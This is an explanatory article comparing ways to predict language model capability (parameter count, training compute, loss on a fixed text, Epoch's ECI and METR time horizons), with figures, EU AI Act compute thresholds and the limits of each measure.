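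Size is a better basis for forecasting knowledge. On Li's revised line, a model with 6 trillion parameters should score about 5 percentage points higher on questions about obscure facts than one with 3 trillion, and a model with 10 trillion about 8 points higher. If Musk's figures are right, Grok 5 should beat Grok-4 on those questions by roughly that much, though individual models often score several points above or below the line. The same figures don't help predict whether Grok 5 will write better programs than Claude Opus 5.5.

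## Which measures predict capability better than parameter count?

Training compute, loss on a fixed text and combined test scores all predict a language model's ability better than its parameter count does. Test scores come closest to what users care about, but they aren't available until the model is finished. Loss can be measured once pretraining is under way. Training compute is the weakest predictor of the three, but forecasters still rely on it because it is the only one that developers can set before a run begins, as they can with parameter count.

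### Training compute

Training compute reflects the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, and it predicts the capability of Meta's Llama models better than parameter count alone. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. Among 14 text-only Llama models released between February 2023 and December 2024, a straight line based on the logarithm of parameter count accounts for 51% of the variation in ECI, while one based on the logarithm of training compute accounts for 94%. Each tenfold increase in compute is associated with an increase of about 12 points in ECI.

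Compute doesn't deserve all of that credit, because Meta improved its text and post-training in the same releases that used more tokens. The link is also looser across developers:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 113.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 116.3 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 111.7 |
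| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.2 |

Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but it took nearly as much compute to train and scores about the same. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. It took five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and scores lower, although the margins of error overlap.

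DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a much bigger exception, scoring 23 points higher than the Llama line predicts for its compute. A model on that line would need over 70 times as much compute to match its score.

Better algorithms explain part of this gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 2 to 22 months. Even the slow end of that range is faster than hardware improved. The study also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did. More recently, the start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million.

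Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, using far less compute than the pretraining had taken. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for the original DeepSeek-V3. On the Llama line, a gain of that size would take more than three times the compute. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when it reasons before answering.

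### How outsiders estimate a closed model's compute

Epoch AI estimates training compute in several ways. If it knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, it multiplies them. For GPT-4, it estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the amount of hardware and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost of training by the price of renting processors.

When a developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI works backwards from test scores:

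- It collects scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models with known compute and for the models it wants to estimate.
- For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. It uses only models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family, since the closed models are probably efficient too.
- It finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median.

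Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute is known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3 70B, about three times the true figure, and 4.6 times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from about mid-2025, has 33 entries. At least seven of them, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, are included on the basis of test scores alone. A fair test of how well compute predicts scores has to leave these out, which removes many of the best closed models.

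Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, because their scores also depend on the computation they use when answering. It also didn't estimate compute this way for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a newer model than the others, because better algorithms would have made the estimate too high. The same caution applies to any forecast that predicts ability from compute using a curve fitted to older models.

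### The change from parameters to compute in EU law

The EU's AI Act also started from parameter count. Under recital 98, part of its explanatory preamble, a model with at least a billion parameters that was trained on a large amount of data counts as having "significant generality", the main requirement for a general-purpose AI model.

In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that use training compute instead of parameter count. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, more than Meta used for Llama 3. OLMo-1B, trained on 3 trillion tokens, used less than a fifth of the threshold compute.

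The stricter rules for systemic risk have depended on compute from the beginning. Compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data all counts towards their threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An annex lists parameter count, along with the number of users, among the criteria the Commission can consider when deciding whether a model below the threshold still poses a systemic risk.

Compute is a better legal test than size because it is harder to meet with a badly trained model, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. After matching DeepSeek's model, Magic made its training run ten times larger and says the resulting model predicted text better than any open-weight base model. Based on the company's comparison with GPT-3, that run used roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the systemic-risk threshold.

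Outsiders can't be sure whether Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same is true of Aramco's Metabrain. Epoch AI estimates from their benchmark scores that Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but an average-sized error could mean that either one is below the threshold. The law makes developers responsible for notifying the Commission because they know the real figures.

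### Loss on a fixed text

A developer can measure how well a model predicts text directly, rather than infer it from inputs such as parameter count and training data. To compare models, the developer measures their loss, or prediction error, on the same text, which must not have been in their training data. More parameters, more training text, better training text and better algorithms can all lower the loss.

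On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base (pretrained) models on text from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that the typical probability they gave to the correct next token was 37% and 40%, respectively. OpenAI gave no parameter counts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), supports using loss as a measure, arguing that most methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. He wants developers to compare their losses and base shared safety standards on them.

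*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and six months at the later one. The speed-up is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute lowers the loss by less and less each year.

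There are several reasons for caution about the factor of seven:

- METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).
- OpenAI's test text is small, and its models split text into tokens in different ways. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer at GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.
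- OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once.

Anthropic's figures give some support to the third explanation. The company published its loss curve on 4 December, and METR found that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different texts, so their loss values aren't directly comparable.

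### What the loss leaves out

The larger problem is that loss measures only pretraining. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126.2 to 153.3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher on ECI. A forecaster using only the loss curve would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025.

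Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measures how much progress is not reflected in the loss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date.

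Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open-weight scores, which rose by 13.3 points a year. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text. This weakens another objection to OpenAI's figures, that newer models predict code better only because they train on more of it.

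The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but only with both loss and date as inputs. Loss alone would rank models of different ages badly. Ivanov also doubts that his result would hold for closed models if developers had agreed to limit loss and could improve their models only in other ways.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index rose faster in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. In a note of 5 December, METR's researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Both indices let models write at length, so progress in that skill can raise scores even when the loss hardly changes. According to Techkoll, METR believes that the balance between the two factors has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. If so, the indices could have risen steadily, first mainly from longer reasoning and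 then from better pretraining. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead researcher of the 2020 scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

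A developer could also raise a model's measured loss on purpose, which matters if regulators or rival companies set limits based on loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss but could be as capable as any other. Outsiders can check the loss of an open-weight base model on any text, but for a closed model they have to trust the developer, because commercial services no longer return the probabilities needed to calculate it.

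### Combining many tests into one score

No single test can track progress for long. Early models get nearly everything wrong on a hard test, and later ones get nearly everything right on an easy test. The ECI solves this by combining 37 tests, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

It uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests:

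chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the parameter *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With *a* = 0.1, the chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is 10 points above the difficulty and 88% if it is 20 points above. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

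The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors make the scale easy to read, but they don't make each point represent the same gain in ability, so going from 110 to 120 may be a larger or smaller improvement in practice than going from 150 to 160.

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Ivanov cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale, so the starting date depends on the method.

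The overall trend also hides differences between companies. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same shift to reasoning, arriving later.

On the ECI, Grok-3 scores 139.1 and Grok-4 scores 146.9, while Grok 4.5, with half as many parameters, scores 153.9. For recent models, the 90% interval is usually two or three points either way, or roughly two or three months of progress. It is much wider for older and smaller models, such as Llama 1 7B, whose score could be anywhere from 86 to 103.

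A high score is good evidence only for work that resembles the tests. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, but not on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The three measures that showed faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in fields such as law or management may have been slower.

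### Task length

An ECI score means little to anyone who doesn't follow the index. METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours instead. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how it works. About 230 tasks, mostly in software, range from one second to more than 20 hours. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person, which METR either measures or estimates. Each model tries each task about eight times, and METR fits the curve

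chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours, not that the model itself works for 12 hours.

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, its horizon was only a little over an hour. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, mainly because there are so few long tasks. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its horizon would even have fallen to 9 hours if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve would drop more steeply.

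The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

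A stable past trend may not continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test new models. None is longer than 30 hours, and at the doubling time of about four months given in the same post, horizons would have passed that length by about July 2026. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

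### The measures side by side

Compute is the best of these measures for predicting the capability of a model that doesn't exist yet, provided the forecast also accounts for improvements in algorithms and post-training. Once a model is finished, test results show its capability better than anything an outsider could infer from size, compute or loss.

| Measure | What an outsider must know | Typical error | Main blind spot |
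|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The published count, or the weights | None for open-weight models; often threefold or more for closed ones | Training text, post-training and reasoning |
| Training compute | Active parameters and training tokens, or hardware and training time | A few percent if these are public; 2.2-fold on average from test scores | Better algorithms and computation at the time of use |
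| Loss on a fixed text | The base model's weights, or the developer's own figures | No published margin for OpenAI's figures | Everything after pretraining, about half of recent open-weight progress |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on several of its tests | Two or three points for recent models | Work that software can't easily check |
| METR time horizon | Results on METR's tasks, most of them private | A factor of two either way | Work outside software, and tasks longer than 30 hours |
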